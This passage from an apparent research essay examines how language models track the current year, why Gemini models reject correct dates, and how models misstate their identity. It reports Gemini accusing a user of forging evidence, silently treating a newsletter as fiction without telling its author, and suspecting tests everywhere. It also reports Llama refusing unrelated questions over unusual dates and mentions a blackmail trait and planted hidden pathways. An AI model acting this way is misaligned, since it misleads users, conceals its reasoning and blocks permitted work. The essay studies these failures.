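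A swap can also give the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion. To test for it, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, all of them inactive on the ordinary test sentences. In a task about "he" and "she", 81–100% of the successful swaps that the search found in the altered models depended mainly on the easier-to-detect kinds of planted pathway. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps showed signs of using a pathway that is normally inactive, though the check can miss some kinds.

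Van Adrichem and colleagues partly guard against this by using a second, cruder method, which gave results consistent with the first. They switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time and for one token at a time, and measured how much the tense probabilities changed. The largest effects came from the year's own tokens in the early layers and the sentence's last token in the late layers. This is consistent with the model computing something about the year at the year's tokens, then passing it to the last token to choose the verb.

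The direction's meaning is less clear. When the researchers took the swapped-in activation from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", more than 90% of the swaps still worked in five of the early layers. In those layers, the direction responds to any four-digit number that looks like a year. The effect fades in later layers, where the direction seems to respond only to numbers used as dates.

They also swapped in activations from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there". The success rate was near zero in most layers but reached 46% in one. They count this as a failure because guessing between two tenses would score 50%. That baseline seems too high. Every sentence in this test began in the past tense and had to move to the present, so swapping along an irrelevant direction would have changed nothing and scored about zero. The direction probably carries some information about tense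 in general in the middle layers.

The experiment tested a hypothesis about the year in a sentence and the tense that depends on it. It did not look for a stored current year. The present appears in the hypothesis only as the boundary between years that go with "was" and years that go with "will". The model may not store "2023" anywhere as the current year.

The researchers found no comparable result for the stated year. They switched off parts of OLMo2-7B as it completed four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The strongest effects often came from the first token of the prompt, even when it was unrelated to time, probably because models direct a lot of spare attention there. The other important tokens and layers varied with the kind of prompt.

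The researchers conclude that there is no consistent mechanism for the stated year. This could be right, but the comparison is uneven because they searched for a tense direction with one sentence pattern and tested the stated year with four. When they kept the same tense direction and only changed the sentence to capital letters, the direction's success rate fell to 74% at best.

### Attempts to move both years

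A developer can bring a model up to date by putting the date in the prompt, fine-tuning on newer text or editing the weights directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried all three on versions of OLMo2-1B.

The prompt test used 351 target years. The model's stated year matched the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, while its tense year matched 1.7% of the time. The researchers had fine-tuned this model with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt. Although 2023 was the only year used in that line during fine-tuning, the model learned to use any year placed there, with an average error of less than half a year. The control model, trained without such a line, stated the right year in only 50.7% of cases and was off by 6.8 years on average.

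The control's tense year matched the target in 1.4% of cases. In both versions, the tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt.

Prompting works better for ordinary use than the low percentages for tense suggest. Of 351 targets, 1.7% is six, and all six must lie between 2019 and 2030, because the tense year never left that range. The prompt and the verbs therefore agreed for six of the twelve targets in that range, including 2029, though one match would have occurred even if the prompt had no effect. Real products need to move a model forward by a year or two, and few need to move it to a distant year such as 1900. Based on this one small model, a prompt moves the tense year part of the way over short distances and does almost nothing over long ones.

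For fine-tuning, the researchers used the eight models with shifted years. For weight editing, they used two existing methods, ROME and MEMIT, which change a small part of the weights. They used ROME to change a single fact, the completion of "The current year is". They used MEMIT to change many links between years and tenses, using sentences that began with phrases like "In 1997 he". The table gives the stated year first and the tense year second.

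| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
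| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the year at which the model switches tense to the target in one of eight attempts, for 2029. It never moved the switch back; all four earlier targets left it at 2020. It moved the switch close to the targets 2041 and 2058, to 2040 and 2050, but the results for the other years weaken the case that fine-tuning nearly succeeded.

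The researchers also measured how well a model's tenses fit the target from 1900 to 2250, by averaging −log *P*(correct tense) over all the years. A model that always gave both tenses a probability of one half would score about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, which is much worse. Their first switch was near the target, but they confidently used the wrong tense for many other years.

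Weight editing gave the cleanest results and best separated the two years. Each edit moved the year it targeted and left the other near 2022. The tense year landed within six years of every target, and the stated year matched every target exactly. MEMIT may have succeeded because it trained on most of the years between the old present and the new one. It rewrote the links one by one and may not have moved any general sense of the present. The two edits were tested separately, so it remains unclear whether applying both to the same model would make the two years agree.

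The tense year may be hard to change partly because so many different sentences teach it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that years form a smooth curve in a model's activations. They trace such shapes to regularities in how often words about time occur together. When they removed every sentence in which two months appear together, the months kept their arrangement, presumably because so many other words vary with the time of year. The link between years and tenses could be just as widely spread across the text, in which case a line in a prompt or a small set of examples would leave most of it intact. That would explain why the order of the years is robust, but not why the boundary between past and future is.

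#### Larger and newer models

The prompt test takes little compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and on OLMo2-7B. Each figure is the share of the 351 targets that the model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year matches | Tense year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
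| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The researchers take this as confirmation that prompting can't reliably move the tense year, which is fair. But Qwen3.5-27B matched 187 different targets, so its verbs followed the prompt across much of the range, which OLMo2-1B's never did. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-9B matched only four.

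Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-2B don't fit the general pattern, since they matched the tense year more often than the stated year. The scoring may partly explain this. The stated year is an average over ten prompts, so one reply that is ten years off moves the average by a year and turns a match into a miss. Exact matching also hides near misses in the tense year, since a model whose verbs always switched one year late would score zero, the same as a model that ignored the prompt. Average errors for these models would distinguish low scores caused by a fixed tense year from those caused by near misses.

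#### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can shift the era its answers imply, even when the subject has nothing to do with the date. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), training a model on outdated bird names in that experiment led it to believe it was in the 19th century.

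This is surprising compared with the shifted-year models, which still used verb tenses that fit 2020 when every date in their examples was moved back 35 years. One possible explanation is that changing the dates leaves the 2020s vocabulary and subjects in the examples unchanged. An obsolete name for a bird is a clue to when the writer lived, and a model that has learned to predict text from many periods could respond to such clues by continuing as a writer from that period would.

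The two experiments also measured different things. Running the tense test on the bird-name model would show whether its grammar had also shifted to the 19th century or only the character it was playing. A model may take on some features of an era without the others. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cites work by Benjamin Breen showing that even pretraining on 19th-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent view from that time.

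### Does verb tense matter to an assistant's answers?

When a system prompt gives the year as 2026 and the user asks a model to continue "In 2025 there", an answer of "will be" doesn't necessarily show that the model is confused about the year. The fragment isn't clearly part of the conversation, so the model could treat it as part of a document, possibly one from 2024, in which "will be" would be reasonable. The same model might use the correct tense in its own reply.

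Tense also seems to depend more on the digits of a year than on knowledge of when things happened. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo2 models 29 openings that name an event without its date. One was "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to games held in 2026, after the models' training data end. The models favored the past tense for every event, both before and after fine-tuning. The phrase "During the..., there" may make "was" likely because people mostly write it about things that are over. Whatever the reason, a model can switch tense at the right year in one construction but not in another, so the tense year doesn't look like the output of a general process for reasoning about time.

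Other experiments show that a year in the text affects a model's factual answers. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion weights sentences to complete, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid, but it becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. The researchers kept only facts for which each model gave the right answer in at least two periods.

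Blocking the flow of information between tokens revealed two routes from the year to the answer. In one, the year changes the model's activation for the name, so that "Ronaldo" becomes something closer to "Ronaldo in 2020". In the other, information passes directly from the year to the last token of the sentence, and the upper layers turn it into a preference for one club. The effects of the two routes roughly add up. When only these routes were open, the year kept 69–90% of its normal effect.

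A date in a system prompt also comes before the user's words, so both routes could in principle carry it. But "Who does Ronaldo play for?" is harder than a sentence that contains the year, because the model first has to treat the date in the prompt as the time the question is about. Niwa and colleagues did not test that step.

A date in the system prompt has effects beyond the stated year, but many of them are useless. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, using questions that didn't depend on the date, and changed only the date in the prompt. Between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as an irrelevant change in how many questions were processed at once.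 Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. This looks like sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, with no sign that the models were using the date to reason.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) comes closer to testing whether information from a prompt affects real tasks. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B false statements, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, and then tasks that depended on them indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the false statement came in a persuasive system prompt, the model mostly used it unless it was absurd, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it. Direct weight editing did worse and often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others, much like the edits that changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses but not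 the year it stated.

These results suggest that a large assistant can plan and calculate with a date from its prompt while still using the verb tenses of its training text. The assistants most people use are much larger than any model in the tense experiments, where the largest had 27 billion weights. According to *Chronologic*, when OpenAI's GPT-6 is told to write a text from 1884, a model trained to date prose usually places the result within four years of 1884. A prompt can evidently shift such a model's style by more than a century, although the result tends to exaggerate how people wrote.

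The tense year is therefore good evidence about pretraining but weak evidence about the quality of an assistant's advice. It could still matter in small ways that are hard to notice. In June 2026 the bookkeeper might ask about tax and read that new thresholds "will take effect in 2025". She could correct the verb herself, but the error may also mean that the model has left out everything that happened after the thresholds took effect. To find out, researchers could give a large assistant the correct date, set it tasks of this kind, and check whether replies with the wrong tense also contain more outdated facts.

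## Why models reject correct evidence about the date

Suppose the model complains about the date on the bookkeeper's invoice, and she answers, "The date is right, it's June 2026." If the model apologises and carries on, it had only made a silent assumption. It had no information about the date, so it used a date based on its training text. If it replies that the year is 2024 and she has probably mistyped, it is showing date disbelief, which means doubting or denying correct evidence about today's date. A single sentence can correct a silent assumption, but disbelief is harder to correct because the model already has the right information and explains it away.

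*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) is a conversation from April 2025 on Google's developer forum. A user was working on a script with Google's model Gemini 2.5, and the script's output included dates in 2025. Gemini's reasoning trace, the working notes that a model writes before its reply, described these dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, Gemini wrote an apology for exaggerating with the word "far", since 3 April 2025 was only about a year away, but it still treated the date as being in the future.

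The user then wrote that today was 3 April 2025. Gemini's trace listed four possible explanations: a typing error (rated most likely), a sincere mistake by the user, a test of Gemini's awareness of the date, and a computer clock set to the wrong year. The list did not include the possibility that Gemini's own date was wrong. Gemini replied that the date was 3 April 2024 and cited its "internal system clock", which language models don't have.

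Such doubts can disrupt ordinary work. In a January 2026 post, *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, another forum user, raoul, described showing a Gemini model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model mistook the date for a bug, tried to fix it and rejected his correction.

### Gemini 3 in November 2025

The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, had early access. According to his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he told the model that the year was 2025, but the model rejected this and kept suggesting that he was tricking it or playing an elaborate joke.

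Karpathy gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it results from Google's image search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery. He later noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and accepted that he had been right.

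Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, an unknown user was contradicting the model's developer, which makes it easier to understand why the model kept rejecting the correct date.

That excuse doesn't apply to a second case in the same review. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. The model treated that date as being in the future, doubted that OpenAI's GPT-5 existed, and decided to edit the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". Its reply gave her the edits she had asked for and didn't mention any of this.

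### Search results from 2026

Search ended the argument with Karpathy, but a model with search can still doubt the date. On 12 February 2026 Jeff Kaufman published several of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning traces in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. The model had search results in these conversations but often took them for fiction.

Kaufman asked who leads the Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its trace it wrote that news stories from 2026 mentioning a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president were something that "screams alternate reality or satire to me". When he asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative models from imagined futures.

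Another question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The model wrongly decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled invented events. Its most direct evidence about the date was its prompt, which correctly gave it as 12 February 2026, but the model counted this as further support for the simulation.

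When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered several explanations for the question, including a faulty system clock, a request for predictions, and "a future model with future data". The last was close to the truth, since the model was running more than a year later than it assumed.

Kaufman adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but spent a lot of time and tokens building hypothetical scenarios. The traces should be read with some caution because Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, which can distort it. Still, they suggest that search can correct a model's answer without changing its belief about the date.

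### How a sound inference can end in the wrong year

A model can reject good evidence without misreading it, if it starts from a bad enough estimate of the date. Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose there are two possibilities: it really is 2026, or someone has staged the evidence. Then

odds of 2026 after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | really 2026) / *P*(evidence | staged).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the evidence is a news article from 2026 that is three times as likely to appear if it is real as if it is staged. A model that gave 2026 a probability of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99, and the article raises them to 3 to 99, or about 3%. A model that gave it 60% starts at odds of 3 to 2, and the same article raises them to 9 to 2, or 82%. Both models used the same likelihood ratio, but their final probabilities are almost eighty points apart because their starting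 probabilities were different.

A prior of 1% makes sense only if the model treats the end of its training data as the present, which is before anyone could have used it. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge cutoff as January 2025 and its release date as 19 February 2026, so no public conversation with the model could have taken place in 2024.

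#### Why ten more articles may not help

The ten articles are not independent evidence if one person may have staged them all, because someone who fakes one article from 2026 will make the other nine match it. The first article multiplies the odds by three, which raises the model's credence from 1% to about 3%. Given that article, the other nine are about as likely if staged as if real, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence stays at about 3%. If the articles were independent, each would multiply the odds by three, and all ten would multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, raising the credence from 1% to 99.8%.

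A third possibility makes the example more like the real conversations. Suppose the model assigns a 94% chance to an honest mistake, such as a typing error or a wrong clock, 5% to staging, and 1% to the year really being 2026. If the cause is an honest mistake, each article is a tenth as likely to appear as it would be in 2026, and each additional article requires another mistake. If the evidence is staged, the first article is a third as likely to appear as it would be in 2026, but later articles are no less likely than they would be in 2026.

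| Articles seen | Honest mistake | Staged | Really 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| 10 | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The articles soon rule out an honest mistake. After that, the odds of staging versus reality stay at 5 to 3, however many more articles the user adds. The numbers are invented, but this reasoning would explain why the accusations can get worse as a user adds evidence. Gemini 2.5 had only a user's word for the date and suggested a typing error. Karpathy gave Gemini 3 many articles and images, which a typing error could not explain, and it accused him of forgery.

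A forum thread called *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024* (2025) describes an exchange on 31 March 2025 in which a user uploaded articles from NPR and *TIME*, a Wikipedia page and one other article, all about events from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 agreed that the documents were consistent with each other and with the date the user gave. It still concluded that the date was 20 June 2024, partly because it could not open the original NPR link and took this as a sign that the page did not exist yet.

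If a model gives the correct explanation almost no chance, strong evidence can push it toward an absurd one. Another user in the April 2025 thread showed Gemini a picture from a security camera, and the model objected to the year. The user played along, claimed to be from the future and offered good evidence. The model became convinced that it was April 2024 and that the user was sending it information from 2025, because time travel explained all the evidence without requiring it to change its date.

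#### Evidence that is hard to stage

Evidence that is hard to fake would help. Search results the model fetches itself are harder for a user to fake than articles pasted into the conversation, which fits what happened to Karpathy. But a model that suspects its whole environment is artificial can also suspect the search tool, as Gemini 3 did in Kaufman's examples.

Dramatic news may make a model less likely to accept the correct date. A model whose training data ends in 2024 might assign a report of Charlie Kirk's assassination a higher probability in a thriller than in a newspaper. If it assigns the report half the probability in reality that it does in fiction, reading the report halves its odds that the year is 2026.

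None of this shows that language models do such a calculation. A simpler process might produce some of the same conversations. Once a model has written that the year is 2024, defending that claim is a natural continuation of the text. This could explain part of Karpathy's long argument, but in Kaufman's traces, doubts appear before the model has given any answer to defend.

### Where Gemini learned to doubt

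The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated the source of this behaviour in an informal 2026 research update. The team asked more broadly why removing bad examples from supervised fine-tuning data so often fails to remove the behaviour they show. It chose three traits that it had found in Gemini and not in other models: date disbelief (which it calls "date confusion"), expressions of distress after repeated criticism, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

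To measure disbelief, the researchers wrote 800 prompts asking the model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model read each reply and the reasoning before it, and flagged the reply if either expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. The score is the percentage of replies flagged. Checking the reasoning mattered because a model that behaved as it did with Blair would show no doubt in its replies.

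The researchers then fine-tuned several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts but with different responses. The prompts were a random sample from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show date disbelief. One copy learned from the original responses in that data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other copies learned from new responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. A model that supplies the responses is called a teacher, and the model that learns from them is its student.

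The student trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro still doubted the date, though less often than its teacher did. The disbelief did not persist in the students trained on responses from Olmo's data, Kimi or GLM. All the students had the same pretraining, prompts and gap between the end of their pretraining text and 2026, so none of these can explain the difference between them. An old cutoff may still be necessary for a model to have any doubts about 2026.

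#### Replacing and removing examples

The researchers next mixed responses from Gemini with those in Olmo's data. When they chose the source for each prompt at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then chose the source based on whether either response mentioned a date, which was true for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The table shows the results.

| Responses on the 734 date-mentioning prompts | Responses on the other 9,266 | Date disbelief |
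|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Gemini | Olmo's data | Yes |
| Olmo's data | Gemini | No |
| Olmo's data | Olmo's data | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Prompts removed | Olmo's data | No, almost unchanged |

Changing these particular 7% of the responses was enough to create or remove the disbelief, whereas in a random mixture, changing 7% would move the score about 7% of the way from one teacher's result to the other's. Yet when the researchers deleted the same prompts and kept Gemini's responses on the rest, the student's disbelief remained.

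The results in the last three rows with Gemini responses are consistent with each other if the 734 prompts mainly teach a student how to treat dates. With replacement, the student is trained on hundreds of examples of an assistant handling dates without suspicion. Deletion leaves few or none, so the student has to infer from 9,266 other responses how this kind of assistant would treat a date. Those responses evidently contain enough of Gemini's manner for the student to develop the same suspicion of dates.

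Google DeepMind's researchers offer two accounts of how this happens. In one, the student takes on the whole character of the sort of assistant that would have written the training responses, including traits that the examples never show. In the other, the filter missed mild forms of doubt in some of the remaining responses, and the student generalises from them. The results in the update do not show which account is right. They are evidence against a single quality of "Gemini-ness" behind all three traits, because the traits responded differently, with distress depending more on the prompts than on the teacher.

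#### Could the responses carry a hidden signal?

Another explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this happens when student and teacher share the same base parameters, even after developers have filtered out every visible trace of the trait. The researchers at Google DeepMind count their result as evidence against this explanation because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

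This argument is good but not conclusive. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, though it was much weaker than within one model. The 734 prompts give a better reason for doubt. If any text from the teacher carried the signal, 734 responses that mention dates should have no more effect than 734 others.

#### Limits of the experiment

The update explains how Gemini's disbelief passes from one model to the next, but not how it began. If Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.1 Pro partly on responses by earlier Geminis, the disbelief could go back at least to Gemini 2.5, whose users were complaining about it in early 2025.

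The experiment also covers only one student model and one kind of task, with a second model as judge. The researchers did not try swapping responses within Google's own fine-tuning data, which might give different results from the 10,000 prompts taken from Olmo. In a companion update, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behave much like the finished models on most safety tests. It warns against assuming the same of other companies' models or future Gemini models.

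### Other possible causes

The student models never went through the rest of Google's post-training, so whatever first caused Gemini's disbelief must have reached them through the teacher's responses. Any explanation of how the disbelief began has to be consistent with this.

One possible cause is that models are trained to object when a question assumes something untrue. A model with old knowledge can mistake a question about recent news for one of these. In 2024 the United States had a Department of Defense, so "Who leads the Department of War?" would have contained a mistake. The same training may also explain why some chatbots rejected true reports in January 2026 that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

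In an experiment in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), this kind of caution led a model to reject true claims along with lies. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which claims about invented people another model would learn, and it had a trusted source for only half of those people. In each run it approved about 2 of roughly 170 lies, but it also rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims, almost exactly the ones without a source. A judge that can't check a new claim can't tell a true one from a lie, so it can avoid being fooled only by rejecting a lot of correct information.

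But Gemini accepted sourced claims in that experiment, whereas Gemini 3 rejected Wikipedia pages and news reports. Caution about unsupported claims can't fully explain this, so Gemini 3 must also have treated the sources as possibly fake.

Training against prompt injection could produce that second doubt. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that a model will obey them. Developers teach models to be wary of such text, and models might become wary of any document that contains surprising facts. This is a reasonable guess, but apparently no one has tested it directly. Researchers could test both ideas by fine-tuning two copies of a model, leaving the relevant examples out of one copy's training data, and giving both copies Google DeepMind's 800 prompts.

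Blair has a different suggestion: Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect a test everywhere. In the example with three possibilities, this would raise the 5% that the model initially gives to staging. (Gemini 3's suspicion of being tested goes well beyond dates, and a later section deals with it.)

Google DeepMind's results count somewhat against Blair's idea. In 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping the responses on those prompts changed disbelief about the date no more than their share of the data would predict. The same was true of prompts that led to refusals or role-play. However, a second model did the labelling, and 23% is a surprisingly high share for a random sample of prompts. If many of the labels were wrong, the errors could have hidden a real effect.

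The simplest explanation for a model getting the date wrong is that it never received the right one. Several users in the April 2025 thread reported that Gemini's web app knew the date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. One pointed out that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user turns them on. The coding tool Antigravity seems to have had a similar problem. According to the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, Gemini in Antigravity invented references for a user's website and every link failed, while the Gemini app found real ones. Missing information explains why a model starts with the wrong year, but not why it rejected the right date when the prompt included it, as happened in Blair's and Kaufman's conversations.

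### Is it only Gemini?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Google's models, but milder or stranger forms of the problem appear elsewhere. A reader of Google DeepMind's update quickly compared Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Qwen did. This is only a web comment without numbers, but it suggests that the trait is less specific to Google than the update implies.

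Meta's Llama models perform worse when given dates far from their training data. In their study of dates in system prompts, Zahran and colleagues also searched for the dates that affected each of the six models most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 percentage points lower on a general-knowledge test when its prompt gave the year as 3846. Llama 3.2 3B scored 20.8 points lower on an instruction-following test when its prompt gave a date in 1963. The researchers traced most of these losses to refusals triggered by the date.

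Llama's standard prompt states the model's knowledge cutoff just above the date, and Llama refused less often when the researchers moved or removed that line. The model seems to have been comparing the two dates. The year 3846 is suspicious, but that was no reason to refuse an unrelated question. Dates between 2024 and 2026 did not hurt Llama's performance in this way, and the four models from other companies showed no significant drop even with the far-off dates.

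The available comparisons of the large commercial models of 2026 are informal. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, a series on the website of the AI vendor Opper, six models argue about a question and vote. In a March 2026 debate about the current year, GPT-5.4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited a system date of 28 March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5 and Qwen 3 235B eventually agreed that it was 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the timestamp as a "test scenario date" and voted for 2025.

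Opper reports that in another of these debates, Gemini 3.1 Pro maintained until the end that the year was 2024. It attributed the other models' answers to hallucination or "artificially injected system prompts", wording that is consistent with training against prompt injection having played a part. In a further debate on Opper's site, Grok 4.1 Fast denied that it was March 2026 and referred to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as future models, although both were taking part.

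Opper's *What year is it today* repeats the question with some newer models. GPT-5.5 answered 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tended to answer 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again insisted on 2024.

These results are weak evidence about disbelief specifically, because each debate is a single run and the format encourages models to defend a position. The models also may not all have received the same information. In one debate on Opper's site, a participant objected that its input contained no date. If a model without a date rejects 2026, it is rejecting another participant's claim, which is more reasonable than rejecting a date in its own system prompt.

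Still, Claude rejected a timestamp, which suggests that disbelief is not confined to Gemini. Gemini's disbelief also seems to be changeable, since it reversed its position in one debate. Opus 4.7 was no longer Anthropic's newest Opus model by June 2026, so the debates provide little evidence about later models. The reader who compared Gemma with Qwen asked Google DeepMind to publish its 800 prompts, which would let other researchers run the same test on current models from every company.

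## What a model believes about its own identity and abilities

To answer the bookkeeper's question, "Or could you do it yourself?", the model needs information about which tools it has, how often it would sort a contract correctly and how long ten years of contracts would take. The date doesn't help much with this. If she wants to look up the price, the model also needs to be able to tell her its name.

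### Where a self-description comes from

A model can draw on five sources when it describes itself, and each tends to produce different mistakes.

| Source | What the model can learn from it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Text about earlier assistants | How people described ChatGPT and other older systems | Taking on an older model's name, limits or knowledge cutoff |
| Responses written by other models | How another company's assistant introduces itself | Naming the wrong developer |
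| Identity examples in post-training | Its own name, in the wordings its developer chose | Giving the right name when asked directly but a wrong one in another language or under an indirect question |
| System prompt | Whatever name and tools the operator lists | Accepting a false name, or having no name to give when the prompt is empty |
| Its own internal states | Perhaps how sure it is of an answer | Inventing a report about its own processing |

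A model's wrong answer about its identity can have several causes, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which one applies. A small company's assistant may introduce itself as ChatGPT because it was trained on ChatGPT conversations from the web, because its developer trained it on responses collected from ChatGPT, or because an operator copied its system prompt from another product.

Training a model on examples about its identity may correct mistaken beliefs about who it is only if the examples are worded in many different ways, as with the descriptions of Pangolin. A model taught to answer "Who are you?" may still fail to name its developer when a user asks whose website to visit about a subscription.

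### How often models give the wrong name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, were the first to systematically measure identity confusion, in which a model misidentifies itself or its developer. They gathered questions from the internet, used a language model to rewrite and expand them to 77, and asked 27 models. They also switched languages, so that a model from an English-speaking country was asked in Chinese.

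Seven of the 27 models (26%) made a mistake about their own identity, most often by naming the wrong creator. The researchers stopped questioning a model after its first mistake, so the 26% doesn't measure how often a model makes such mistakes.

Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, passed the test. Users had earlier caught it naming OpenAI as its developer and sending them to an OpenAI link, but when tested it answered every identity question with the same short introduction. This suggests that a developer can fix the problem quickly once it becomes embarrassing.

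Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discovered the problem by accident when GPT-4o behaved differently on ChatGPT's website and through the API. They asked it which AI model it was, and then which version of Claude, Gemini and GPT it was. On the website, where the system prompt apparently begins by naming ChatGPT and OpenAI, it gave the right model family every time and corrected questions that assumed it was another company's model. Through the API, with no system prompt, when asked which Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also typically accepted that it was Claude.

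Reasoning models, which write working notes before they reply, did far better. Lehr and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 the same four questions 20 times each, again without a system prompt. The models named their own family in 314 of the 320 trials. All six failures came from the OpenAI models, which gave a wrong name four times and refused to answer twice.

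The working notes may help a model notice a false assumption in a question. But these models were also newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their developers may have given them more identity examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also measured only whether a model identified its model family, and none of the four gave its exact model name.

More recent tests show that the problem persists. In *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract system prompts, 11 of 41 models named another developer, most often OpenAI. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, set out to provoke such mistakes in 16 models with 12 indirect prompts. One invites the model to imagine a film detective who has tracked down its origins, and asks which organisation the detective would accuse. Each prompt started ten separate conversations, with up to three follow-up questions if the model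 dodged. (Models that can't read images received only nine of the prompts.)

Models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Newer versions had much lower rates, with a drop from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. These are rates under pressure, so an ordinary user would see far fewer mistakes. Another model judged the answers, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample by hand, they found that the judge had not consistently distinguished direct claims from hedged ones.

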